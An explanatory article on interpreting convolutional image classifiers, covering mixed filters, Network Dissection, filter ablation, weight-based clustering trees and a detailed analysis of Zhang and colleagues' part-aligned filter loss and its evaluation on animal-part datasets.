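# Interpreting convolutional networks with part-aligned filters and trees of clustered weights

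## What a convolutional filter computes and why it is hard to interpret

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes in an image and, if it is a classifier, outputs a score for each class the image might belong to. It processes the image in a series of layers. The convolutional layers consist of filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. Each filter slides across the layer's input and marks where some visual pattern occurs. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the network's final answers are mostly right, but it does not require any single filter to detect something a person could name. Interpreting the network means working out what its filters detect and how their outputs combine into a decision.

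### One image through a small classifier

Suppose a convolutional filter has three by three weights, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right, and is applied to a grey image six pixels wide and six high, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At each position, the network multiplies each of the nine pixels under the filter by the weight over it and sums the products, usually adding a learned constant called the bias. Before the bias is added, the sum is 3 if the patch is black except for a white right-hand column, 0 if its brightness is even, and −3 if it is black except for a white left-hand column. So this filter detects vertical edges that go from dark to light, left to right. The filter fits into the image at sixteen positions, which gives a four by four grid of numbers called its feature map. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function applied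 to the map, then replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged.

A layer has many filters, each with its own feature map. A filter in the second layer slides over all the maps of the first layer. If there are eight, it has 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 weights and can respond to combinations of edges, such as a corner. Each number in its map depends on a five-by-five block of pixels in the original image, called its receptive field. Pooling layers, which commonly keep only the largest number in each small block of a map, widen the receptive field, so that filters in later layers can respond to a whole head or wheel. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) points out that the region that actually drives an activation is smaller than the filter sizes imply. This matters whenever someone outlines that region on a photograph to show what a filter detects.

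Papers in this literature often use AlexNet and VGG-16. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, the last with 256 filters. VGG-16 has thirteen, the last with 512 filters, each of which produces a 14 by 14 map of numbers. The last convolutional layer in a network is called the top convolutional layer. Fully connected layers follow it, and each of their outputs is a weighted sum of all the inputs, not just those inside a sliding window. The final fully connected layer produces one number per class, the class score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

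In the simplest design, the network collapses each feature map into a single number $x_n$ and feeds these numbers to a single fully connected layer. The score is then $s = \sum_n w_n x_n$, and filter $n$ contributes $w_n x_n$. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, used this to explain single predictions. They trained a linear classifier of human actions on the filter outputs of a deep network and ranked the filters by $w_n x_n$. For one photograph that the classifier labelled "fishing", the top filters were detectors for a person, a tree, a river and water. VGG-16, by contrast, has three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so no fixed weight links a filter to a class, and how far a filter moves the score depends on the other activations for the same image.

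### Filters that respond to several things

A ranking like the one for "fishing" is only as reliable as the names on the filters. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) describe a high-layer filter that both the head and the legs of a cat can activate. Suppose that its collapsed activation on a photograph is 5 and its weight for the class "cat" is 2. The filter adds exactly 10 to the cat score, but the 10 may come from the head, the legs, or both, and we can't tell which from the filter's name. The feature map would show where the filter fired in this one image, but the weight of 2 would still apply to heads and legs alike, so we couldn't conclude in general that "the network relies on heads to recognise cats".

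Some filters respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined a unit in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They synthesised images that excite the unit strongly and found eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in them, but no subtle feature that cats and cars might share. Such filters also make connections between layers harder to interpret, because if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible links. Olah and colleagues also found a possible reason such filters form. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads its signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition and think it saves units, because later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two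 rarely appear together. This explanation is plausible for that circuit, and they offer it as a hypothesis about networks in general.

A filter that responds to several different patterns is mixed (the usual technical term is polysemantic), while one that responds consistently to a single pattern is disentangled. The distinction depends on what counts as one pattern. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) shows an AlexNet filter that responds to sheep, horses and cows. This filter is mixed if each animal counts as a separate pattern, but it appears to detect the torso of a grazing animal, which can also count as a single pattern.

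"Disentangled" has another established meaning for generative models that produce images from a short list of numbers called latent variables. There it means that each latent variable controls one factor of the image, such as pose or lighting, independently of the others. For the classifiers discussed here, the word describes only filters and does not imply that they are statistically independent.

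Interpreting a convolutional network requires explaining both what each filter detects and how the network combines its filters to recognise a class. The weights are hard to interpret if many filters each respond to several unrelated patterns, but even a complete list of what the filters detect would not explain how the network combines them. Zhang, Wu and Zhu addressed the first problem with a training loss that ties each filter to one object part. Later work addressed the second with a decision tree built from the filter weights behind each prediction.

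### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) is the standard early attempt to name filters in large numbers. It sorts visual concepts into six kinds: objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. The group assembled examples of them in Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel.

The method leaves the network as it is and treats each filter as if it were an attempt to outline each concept. It runs every Broden image through the network and finds, for each filter, the threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed, counted over all images and positions. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the labelled image and keeps the region above the threshold. Then it compares this filter region with the region that carries the concept's label, by intersection over union:

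$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in at least one of them}}$$

Both counts are totals over all the images that have labels of the concept's kind. If a filter's regions cover 100 pixels, the concept covers 150 and they share 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A filter counts as a detector if its highest score for any concept exceeds 0.04, and it is named after that concept.

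The 0.04 threshold is low, but a filter with a low overlap score can still detect a concept well, judging by a follow-up paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). One filter in a VGG-16 scene classifier scored only 0.09 for aeroplanes, yet a simple cut-off on its peak activation separated photographs of aeroplanes from those of other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, on a dataset the network had never trained on. A filter can score low because it responds to the right object but outlines it imprecisely.

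The main finding concerns depth. Colours and textures dominate the low layers, while object and part detectors are more common higher up. Zhou and colleagues, in the longer version of the study, give the counts for AlexNet. These cover the filters for which human raters accepted a short written description:

| AlexNet layer | Filters | With an accepted description | Colour | Texture | Part | Object |
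|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 |

Materials and scenes make up the remainder. The trend is clear enough, but parts are scarce even in the top layer, with 16 filters against 114 for objects. The training data may be part of the reason, since this AlexNet learned to classify scenes, and scenes are made of objects. Zhang and colleagues later grouped objects and parts together as patterns with definite shapes, and the other four kinds as textures. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it obscures how rarely this network learned to detect parts without being trained to.

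Raters found the automatic names descriptive for 71% of the describable filters in layer 5 and 37% in layer 1, compared with 91% and 82% for descriptions that people had written.

Individual filters line up with human concepts more than chance would predict. Bau and colleagues tested this because a method with 1,197 concepts to choose from might find a match for any direction in a network's activations. They replaced the 256 outputs of AlexNet's top convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation, which destroys no information because the next layer can undo it. The number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. The rotated network classifies exactly as well as the original, so high accuracy does not require this alignment, and it is reasonable to try to improve the filters by changing the training.

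Network Dissection, however, is poorly suited to studying mixed filters. It gives only one name to a filter that scores high enough for both "cat" and "car", and no name to a filter that detects something outside Broden, such as the corner of a room. It also scores filters one at a time, so it misses concepts that several filters represent jointly. Fong and Vedaldi showed how common these are. For each concept, they learned a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer and compared it with the best single filter. In AlexNet's top convolutional layer, the combination was at least as good at outlining the concept for 75.7% of concepts, and at telling whether an image contained it for 88.1%. On many images that did contain a concept, the best single filter's region missed it, often because no activation cleared the threshold. A filter's strongest responses, which are what most papers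 print, are therefore a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

### Which filters a class depends on

A direct way to study how filters combine is to switch some off. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit barely changes a network's overall accuracy but greatly lowers it on a subset of classes. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues extended this work using a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set the output of chosen filters in the top convolutional layer to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell one class from all the rest. Guessing scores 50% on this test.

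For the class "ski resort", the four most important filters detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four of the 512 filters lowered accuracy on the class from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those twenty filters left, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts. The pattern is similar when averaged over all the classes.

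So each class depends on a few filters, and classes share some of them. In the same network, the filters that matched concepts best were important to many classes, while filters important to one class or none matched worse. This is a correlation in one ordinary network, so it is weak evidence about networks trained to tie each filter to a single class. But it is a reason not to assume that a filter that serves one class also detects one nameable thing.

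### Comparing weights and building trees

Lists of important filters quickly get too long to work with, and a tree that groups similar classes or images is easier to read. Building the tree requires a measure of similarity and a rule for merging groups.

The usual measure is cosine similarity. Write down how strongly each filter counts towards a class as a list of numbers, a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

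$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where $u \cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Doubling every weight of a class changes nothing, so the measure compares the mix of filters and ignores how large the weights are.

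Here are invented weights for four classes over three filters, one of them mixed:

| Class | Head filter | Leg-and-car-front filter | Wheel filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Dog | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every vector has length 5. Cat and dog have similarity (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, car and bicycle 20/25 = 0.80, dog and car 12/25 = 0.48, and cat and car 9/25 = 0.36. Bicycle has similarity 0 with both animals.

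Agglomerative clustering builds a tree by starting with each class as its own group and repeatedly merging the two most similar groups. Cat and dog merge first, at 0.96. A common rule measures the similarity between two groups by averaging over their members, so the similarity between the cat-dog pair and car is (0.48 + 0.36)/2 = 0.42. This is lower than the 0.80 between car and bicycle, so those two merge next. The two pairs then merge at 0.21, the average of the four similarities between them. The resulting tree has an animal branch and a vehicle branch. Other rules use only the most similar or least similar members of the two groups, which would put the last merger at 0.48 or 0, respectively.

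All of the similarity between the animals and the car comes from the mixed filter. If that filter is split into a leg filter and a car-front filter, both similarities, 0.48 and 0.36, drop to 0. A tree built on mixed filters can therefore place classes near each other because they share a filter, even when they share no visual feature. The clustering procedure also returns a tree for any set of vectors, including random ones, so a tidy tree is not in itself evidence that the network organises its classes that way.

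Which concepts appear similar also depends on the task used to learn their vectors. Fong and Vedaldi compared concepts by the weights they learned for the filters in AlexNet's top convolutional layer. With weights learned for outlining objects, the nearest concepts to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). With weights learned for telling whether an image contains a dog, they were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65).

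## A training loss that ties each filter to one object part

Ordinary training does not penalize a mixed filter, such as the leg-and-car-front filter above, as long as the class scores are correct. Zhang and colleagues add such a penalty. Their filter loss is low when a filter's feature map has a single compact peak on images of one class and stays near zero on images of every other class. The training images have class labels but no part labels, and the part a filter detects may have no name, such as half a head or the place where the torso meets the tail.

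### Where the loss sits in the network

Zhang and colleagues start from AlexNet or one of three VGG networks, keeping the convolutional weights from earlier training on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They apply the filter loss to every filter in the top convolutional layer, then add another convolutional layer above it with the same number of filters and apply the loss there too. They initialize the weights of the new layer and the fully connected layers from scratch, then train the whole network on the new classes. They chose the top of the network because Network Dissection had found that low layers mostly respond to colours and textures.

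The loss has no term that compares one filter with another, so it doesn't prevent ten filters from all learning the same object part, such as the head. Because each filter is treated separately, one is enough to explain the method. Its feature map $x$ is an $n$ by $n$ grid whose entries $x_{ij}$ are never negative, because they are the outputs of a ReLU. *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reuses the same loss with $n$ between about 6 and 14.

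### One template for each place the part could be

A cat's head can appear anywhere in a photograph. So for each of the $n^2$ positions on the map, Zhang and colleagues write down what an ideal feature map would look like if the part were there. These ideal maps are the positive templates. The template for position $\mu$, written $T_\mu$, has the entries

$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\|[i,j]-\mu\|_1}{n},\; -1\right)$$

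where $\|[i,j]-\mu\|_1$ is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and $\mu$. The constant $\tau$ sets the overall scale and $\beta$ sets how steeply the template falls away from its centre. Zhang and colleagues use $\tau = 0.5/n^2$ and $\beta = 4$. They could have used straight-line distance, which gives a round template, but counting steps is faster to compute. A single negative template, $T^-$, covers images that should not activate the filter at all, and has $-\tau$ in every cell. That makes $n^2 + 1$ templates.

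On a six by six map with $\beta = 4$, the entries of a positive template are:

| Steps from the centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | $\tau$ | $\tau/3$ | $-\tau/3$ | $-\tau$ |

The template is a small diamond of positive values surrounded by negative ones. With $\beta = 4$, the values change sign at a quarter of the map's width from the diamond's center and reach their minimum at half the width. Away from the border, the diamond covers 5 of the 36 cells here (14%) and 25 of the 196 cells on VGG-16's 14 by 14 maps (13%). The template therefore largely fixes the size and shape of a "part" before training starts.

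The fit between a map and a template is the sum of the products of matching cells, $\sum_{ij} x_{ij}t_{ij}$, which the papers write as a matrix trace, $\mathrm{tr}(x \cdot T)$. A map with one peak of 10 and zeros elsewhere has a fit of $10\tau$ with the template centred on that peak. If the same activation is split into two peaks of 5 that are three or more steps apart, a template centred on either peak gives $5\tau - 5\tau = 0$, and no template centred between them does better. The fit falls less when the peaks are closer, with a best fit of about $3.3\tau$ at two steps apart and about $6.7\tau$ at one step, so this measure treats two neighbouring peaks like one slightly blurred peak.

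The template's negative entries penalize the second peak. If the template's lowest value were zero, a distant second peak would not change the score. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the longer journal version of the work, gives this as the reason for the floor of −1 in the formula. Against the negative template, the map with one peak and the map with two both score $-10\tau$, while an all-zero map scores 0, the highest score that template allows.

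### The forward mask

The templates also act as masks when the network processes an image. The network finds the filter's strongest activation, at position $\hat\mu$, takes the template centred there and passes on

$$x^{\text{masked}} = \max(x \circ T_{\hat\mu},\; 0)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two grids cell by cell. Suppose, on the six by six map, that the peak is 10, a neighbouring cell holds 6, a cell two steps away holds 4 and a cell on the far side holds 9. The next layer receives $10\tau$, $2\tau$, 0 and 0. The 9 disappears, although it was almost as strong as the peak.

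The network does this to every image, both in training and in use, and always with a positive template, even when the image belongs to the wrong class. It has no alternative in use, because the class is unknown. During training the mask counts as a constant, as Zhang and colleagues explain in the paper that reuses the loss, so gradients pass through the multiplication but not through the choice of position.

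The mask leaves one compact spot in a filter's map whatever the filter has learned, and Zhang and colleagues visualise and evaluate their filters on the masked maps. A clean image of a filter firing on a bird's head is therefore partly due to the mask, and is weaker evidence about the filter's weights than it seems. A useful control is a network that has the mask but not the filter loss. The 2018 conference paper doesn't include one, but Zhang and colleagues added it in the journal version.

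### From fit to mutual information

To turn the fit into a loss, Zhang and colleagues treat it as a probability. Let $\mathbf{X}$ be the set of maps that the filter produces over all the training images. The likelihood of a map given a template is

$$p(x \mid T) = \frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\Big(\sum_{ij} x_{ij}t_{ij}\Big), \qquad Z_T = \sum_{x \in \mathbf{X}} \exp\Big(\sum_{ij} x_{ij}t_{ij}\Big)$$

Dividing by $Z_T$ makes the likelihoods for one template sum to 1 over the images. So $p(x \mid T)$ is the share of the template's total fit that belongs to this map. It compares images for a given template, and Bayes' rule is needed to compare templates for a given image:

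$$p(T \mid x) = \frac{p(T)\,p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_T p(T)\,p(x \mid T)$$

An all-zero map scores 0 against every template, but the division by $Z_T$ also lets it match the negative template. A positive template has strong matches among the other images, so its $Z_T$ is large and the all-zero map's share of it is tiny. No map scores above 0 against the negative template $T^-$, so its $Z_T$ stays small and the all-zero map's share is larger.

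Bayes' rule needs a prior probability for each template. Zhang and colleagues give each positive template $\alpha/n^2$ and the negative one $1-\alpha$, with $\alpha = n^2/(1+n^2)$. Substituting this value gives

$$p(T_\mu) = \frac{\alpha}{n^2} = \frac{1}{n^2+1}, \qquad p(T^-) = 1 - \frac{n^2}{n^2+1} = \frac{1}{n^2+1}$$

so all the templates are equally likely beforehand, at 1/37 each on a six by six map. This is a neutral choice and a poor estimate of how often the part is missing. In a network with six equally common classes, five images in six should leave a given filter silent.

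The filter loss is the negative mutual information between the maps and the templates:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -MI(\mathbf{X};\mathbf{T}) = -\sum_{T} p(T)\sum_{x} p(x \mid T)\,\log\frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}$$

Mutual information measures how much a map reduces our uncertainty about which template applies. It is 0 when every map fits all templates equally well, and it reaches its maximum of $\log(n^2+1)$ when every map fits exactly one template. For $n = 6$, the maximum is about 3.6 in natural logarithms, so training is meant to lower the loss from near 0 towards −3.6.

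How sharply the templates are distinguished depends on the scale of the activations. With $n = 6$, $\tau$ is 1/72, so the lone peak of 10 has a fit of only 0.14, and since $e^{0.14}$ is 1.15, the templates are almost equally plausible. A lone peak has to reach a few hundred before its own template is clearly more plausible than the ones centred next to it. A broader patch of activation can have a lower peak, because the fit adds up its cells.

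### Splitting the loss into three terms

Zhang and colleagues show in an appendix that the loss is a constant plus two entropies. Entropy measures uncertainty. For probabilities $p_k$, it is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is 0 when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely.

Mutual information equals the entropy of the templates minus the entropy that remains once we know the map, so

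$$\text{Loss}_f = -H(\mathbf{T}) + H(\mathbf{T} \mid \mathbf{X})$$

$$H(\mathbf{T} \mid \mathbf{X}) = -\sum_x p(x) \sum_{T} p(T \mid x)\log p(T \mid x)$$

Now group the positive templates together as $\mathbf{T}^+$. The probability that the map matches any of them is $p(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid x) = \sum_\mu p(T_\mu \mid x)$. Given that it does match one of them, the probability of position $\mu$ is $\tilde p(T_\mu \mid x) = p(T_\mu \mid x)/p(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid x)$. Replacing each $p(T_\mu \mid x)$ by the product of these two turns its logarithm into a sum, and since the $\tilde p$ add up to 1,

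$$\sum_\mu p(T_\mu \mid x)\log p(T_\mu \mid x) = p(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid x)\log p(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid x) + p(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid x)\sum_\mu \tilde p(T_\mu \mid x)\log \tilde p(T_\mu \mid x)$$

Putting this back and collecting terms gives

$$\text{Loss}_f = -H(\mathbf{T}) + H(\mathbf{T}' \mid \mathbf{X}) + \sum_x p(\mathbf{T}^+, x)\, H(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid X = x)$$

where $\mathbf{T}' = \{T^-, \mathbf{T}^+\}$ has just two options, "absent" and "present somewhere", and

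$$H(\mathbf{T}' \mid \mathbf{X}) = -\sum_x p(x)\sum_{T \in \{T^-, \mathbf{T}^+\}} p(T \mid x)\log p(T \mid x)$$

$$H(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid X = x) = -\sum_\mu \tilde p(T_\mu \mid x)\log \tilde p(T_\mu \mid x)$$

The preprint, the conference paper and the journal version all omit the minus sign from the last formula. The algebra above shows that it belongs there. Without it, the loss would be lowest for maps that match many positions equally well, which is the opposite of the aim.

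For example, suppose a map matches the negative template with probability 0.2 and each of two positive templates with probability 0.4. Its total entropy is 1.52 bits. Uncertainty about whether the part is present accounts for 0.72 bits. Uncertainty about its position accounts for the other 0.80 bits, because two equally likely positions give 1 bit, weighted by the 0.8 probability that the part is present.

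The constant $-H(\mathbf{T})$ depends only on the prior, so it has no effect on training. The term $H(\mathbf{T}' \mid \mathbf{X})$, which Zhang and colleagues call the inter-category entropy, is low when each map is clearly on or off. The spatial entropy is low when an active map clearly matches one position and high when it matches several equally well. The two-peak map from earlier has a high spatial entropy once its activations are large, because it fits the templates at both peaks equally well.

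Despite its name, the formula for "inter-category entropy" contains no class labels. A filter that fired clearly on half the cats and half the dogs, and not at all on the rest, would have a low inter-category entropy. Zhang and colleagues introduce class labels only when they approximate the gradient.

### Choosing a class and computing the gradient

Each filter gets the class whose images activate it most. For every class $c$, with training images $\mathbf{I}_c$, the method adds up all the activations in each map, averages the totals over the class and takes the largest:

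$$\hat c = \arg\max_c \; \underset{I \in \mathbf{I}_c}{\text{mean}} \sum_{ij} x_{ij}$$

If a filter's maps add up to an average of 40 on cat images, 25 on dog images and 5 on car images, the rule assigns the filter to the cat class. Several filters can be assigned to the same class, and a class may get none.

The class then determines a target template $\hat T$ for each image. For a cat filter and a cat image, it is the positive template at the strongest activation. For a cat filter and any other image, it is the negative template. The exact gradient sums over all the templates, but Zhang and colleagues keep only the target's term, on the argument that after the first stretch of training its exponential dwarfs the others. They also treat $Z_T$ as a constant, which they estimate from a subset of the maps and update gradually. With the likelihoods written out as above, the result is

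$$\frac{\partial \text{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}} \approx -\,p(\hat T)\;\hat t_{ij}\;p(x \mid \hat T)\,\log\frac{p(x \mid \hat T)}{p(x)}$$

The main text of all three versions prints this gradient without the leading minus, though the proof in the preprint's appendix has it.

Training moves each activation against its gradient. If the logarithm is positive, the step goes in the intended direction. On a cat image, the cat filter's activations rise inside the diamond and fall outside it. On a dog image they fall everywhere, since every entry of $T^-$ is $-\tau$. But the logarithm is positive only if the map fits its target better than it fits the templates on average. If a cat filter responds as strongly to a dog image as it does to cats, its map fits the negative template very badly, so the logarithm is negative and the step reverses, although the factor $p(x \mid \hat T)$ then makes it small.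 As written, the filter loss strengthens a filter's existing selectivity but does little to correct strong responses to the wrong category, so the classification loss has to correct them.

The two losses meet at the feature map. If $\bar L$ is the classification loss averaged over the training images, the total gradient $g_{ij}$ that reaches cell $x_{ij}$ is

$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial \bar L}{\partial x_{ij}} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial \text{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

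Backpropagation carries the gradient of the sum down through the lower layers, so they adapt to the filter loss as well. In the preprint, the weight $\lambda$ is $5 \times 10^{-6}$ times the filter's average peak activation. In the conference paper, Zhang and colleagues also divide it by the number of the current pass through the training data, so for the same activations, $\lambda$ on the tenth pass is a tenth of its value on the first. The filter loss therefore acts mostly early in training, and the classification loss dominates later.

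### Does one peak mean one part?

Zhang and colleagues write that high mutual information indicates a high probability that the filter represents the same part across images. But the loss does not require this, because a template describes only where a filter fires, not what it fires on. If a filter responded only to the head in one cat photograph and only to the tail in another, each map would have a single peak and fit a template perfectly.

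The loss somewhat favours filters that detect one part, though only indirectly. Most photographs of cats show the head and the legs together, so a filter that detects both will usually have two peaks and a worse fit. I expect the loss to be good at separating patterns that tend to appear side by side, but poor at separating patterns within a class that rarely appear in the same picture, such as a cat's face from the front and the back of its head. Zhang and colleagues test whether trained filters stay on one part by measuring how a filter's peak moves relative to annotated landmarks.

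### The assumptions about parts and textures

Zhang and colleagues penalise repeated peaks because they assume that a shape that recurs across an object is more likely to be a low-level texture than a part. Animals' eyes and legs are obvious counterexamples. For eyes, they argue that the left and right eyes have mirror-image surroundings, so two different filters can learn them. This is plausible for a high-layer filter, whose receptive field covers much of the face around the eye. In a small or distant face, the two eyes may also be only about a cell apart on the feature map, so the loss barely separates them. The argument is weaker for the four legs of a horse, or the wheels of a bicycle seen from the side, because the copies are far apart and their surroundings differ only slightly.

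The assumption also fails when a texture is the best evidence for a class. Zebras and tigers are among the thirty animals that Zhang and colleagues used, and a filter that detected stripes would fire all over the coat and fit no template well. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not suit textural patterns or low layers, where textures dominate. They met a similar limit with a separate explainer network, which was meant to reconstruct an ordinary network's later features from part filters. The part filters alone were not enough, so they added a second track of ordinary filters to carry the texture.

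A related assumption is that each image contains a single object. If a picture shows two cats, a head filter can respond to both heads, but the mask deletes the weaker response before the next layer can use it. This may do little harm when the network only has to detect whether a cat is present, but it would matter for counting or outlining cats. The experiments hardly tested this assumption, because Zhang and colleagues cropped the positive images to the object's bounding box for the networks that recognise a single animal.

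Cropping does not deal with hidden parts, and here the method's implementation differs from its description. The journal version introduces the negative template for images in which the part does not appear, but the target template depends on the image's class, not on whether the part is visible. If a cat's head is behind a sofa, the target is still a positive template, centred on the spot where the head filter activated most, and the loss treats that spot as the head.

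### One class per part

The filter loss's strongest assumption is that classes do not share parts. Zhang and colleagues defend it with the example of cats' and dogs' eyes, which they take to differ in their surroundings. That may hold for faces, but it is harder to believe for the torsos of grazing animals. Fong and Vedaldi found a single AlexNet filter for the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Under the filter loss, that filter would have to be assigned to one of the three classes, and the other two would need torso filters of their own.

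This makes the number of classes a practical limit. A layer of 512 filters gives each of six classes about 85, and each of thirty classes about 17. With ImageNet's thousand classes, there would be roughly one filter for every two classes. Thirty is the largest number of classes that Zhang and colleagues tried. They acknowledge the problem in both the conference paper and the journal version, and in the latter they say that accuracy would fall "a bit" unless the layer had many more filters. That seems optimistic for a layer with fewer filters than classes, though a network can still recognise a class from other classes' filters, so accuracy may not fall as much as the filter counts alone would lead one to expect. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues had named filters for shared parts and for distinctive textures as future work, but they added neither in the journal version.

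### What the journal version changed

The loss in the journal version is mathematically the same. Zhang and colleagues now define it as the mutual information between feature maps and part locations, with one dummy location for an absent part, and use the templates to compute the likelihood of a map given a location. The journal version keeps the template formula, prior, class assignment and approximate gradient.

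The journal version makes several changes around the loss. Training now updates $\beta$, so its value is only approximately 4. Since a larger $\beta$ narrows the diamond, the size of a part is no longer completely fixed in advance. The journal version also describes the mask as a separate layer, independent of the loss, so a network can be trained with one and not the other. Because the part-trained networks are one layer deeper than the originals, it adds a fairer baseline, an ordinary network with an extra ordinary convolutional layer. The earlier versions described the filters as maximising the information that the feature maps hold about the image while "forgetting" what is irrelevant. The journal version corrects this to minimising that information, which is consistent with forgetting.

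In both the conference paper and the journal version, Zhang and colleagues exclude residual networks, whose skip connections carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output. They explain that skip connections make a single feature map contain patterns from different filters, and that leaving these networks out simplifies the story or the evaluation. The paper on the explainer network also excludes dense networks, which pass earlier feature maps forward too, for a similar reason. In Zhang's lecture slides, *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, the examples for the filter loss are again only AlexNet and VGG networks, while ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 appear as examples for a different method, which analyses networks after training.

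For example, suppose that a filter in the last block of a residual network has a peak of 10 on a cat's head, and that the skip connection brings in a peak of 8 on the legs from the same channel. The next layer receives the sum, which has both peaks. Applying the loss to the filter before the addition would tie the filter to one part, but the next layer would still receive a channel that mixes two parts. Applying it to the sum would constrain every earlier filter that feeds the channel, and the mask would remove the peak on the legs that the skip connection was there to preserve. This argument is based on the architecture. Zhang and colleagues report no failed attempt, so how badly the loss would do on a residual network is an open question.

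Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, a paper with Zhang as its corresponding author, object that the earlier filters can represent only parts in "ball-like areas". This limit comes from the templates, which use the same compact diamond at every position and so cannot describe a long neck or the sky behind a bird. Their loss uses no templates. Instead, it divides a layer's filters into groups and measures the similarity of two filters by the correlation between their feature maps over the training images, plus 1 to keep it from going negative. Training raises the similarity within each group relative to the group's similarity with the whole layer. A group can settle on a region of any shape. The filters within a group are meant to duplicate one another, each covering almost the whole region, but the loss discourages different groups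 from settling on the same region.

Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50, two dense networks and two VGG networks this way. They attached the loss to a layer in the fourth stage of the residual networks and to the top convolutional layer of the others. Filters can therefore be shaped during training even in networks with skip connections. But this result provides little evidence about the template loss, because a correlation between two maps is meaningful however many peaks they have, while the fit to a template is not.

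## How well part-trained filters match real parts, and what they cost in accuracy

The filter loss doesn't use part labels, but Zhang and colleagues needed them to check whether it works, so they used three sets of animal photographs in which people had already marked body parts. Pascal VOC Part has outlines of the parts of birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep. The ILSVRC 2013 Animal-Part set has boxes around the heads and legs of thirty kinds of animal. CUB200-2011 has 11,800 photographs of birds with the centres of 15 body parts marked. Zhang and colleagues treated its 200 species as one class.

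The researchers modified AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-M and VGG-S. In single-class training, a network learned to tell images of one animal from other images, so Pascal VOC Part, which has six animals, required six networks per architecture. In multi-class training, one network learned all six VOC animals or all thirty ILSVRC animals. They used multi-class training only with the VGG networks. They tried it with two classification losses, softmax, under which the network divides probability among the classes, and logistic, under which it gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each class. The ordinary networks in the comparison started from the same ImageNet weights and trained on the same photographs.

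### Part interpretability

Part interpretability adapts Network Dissection's overlap score to single photographs. A filter's region is again the area where its activation is in its top 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues compare this region with each annotated part and count a match if the intersection over union exceeds 0.2. For filter $f$ and part $k$, the score is the share of matches among the photographs that show the part, and the filter keeps the score of its best part:

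$$P_{f,k} = \underset{I \text{ with part } k}{\text{mean}} \mathbf{1}\big(\text{IoU}^I_{f,k} > 0.2\big), \qquad P_f = \max_k P_{f,k}$$

If a filter matches the head in 60 of 100 photographs that show a head, and the torso in 30 of 100 that show a torso, its part interpretability is 0.6, the higher of the two rates. Zhang and colleagues average this score over all the filters in the layer. They merged the finer labels into four or five parts per animal, so a cat's eyes, ears and nose all count as its head.

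These are the averages for single-class networks on Pascal VOC Part:

| Network | Ordinary | Part-trained |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 |

Part training raised the score for every animal and architecture except VGG-S on sheep, where the score fell from 0.287 to 0.251. It also raised the scores of all the six-class networks. With softmax, VGG-16 went from 0.723 to 0.897, VGG-M from 0.502 to 0.734 and VGG-S from 0.435 to 0.601. But even without the filter loss, the six-class VGG-16 scored 0.723, close to the 0.770 of the part-trained single-class networks. The score depends a lot on the training task, so it's only safe to compare networks trained on the same task.

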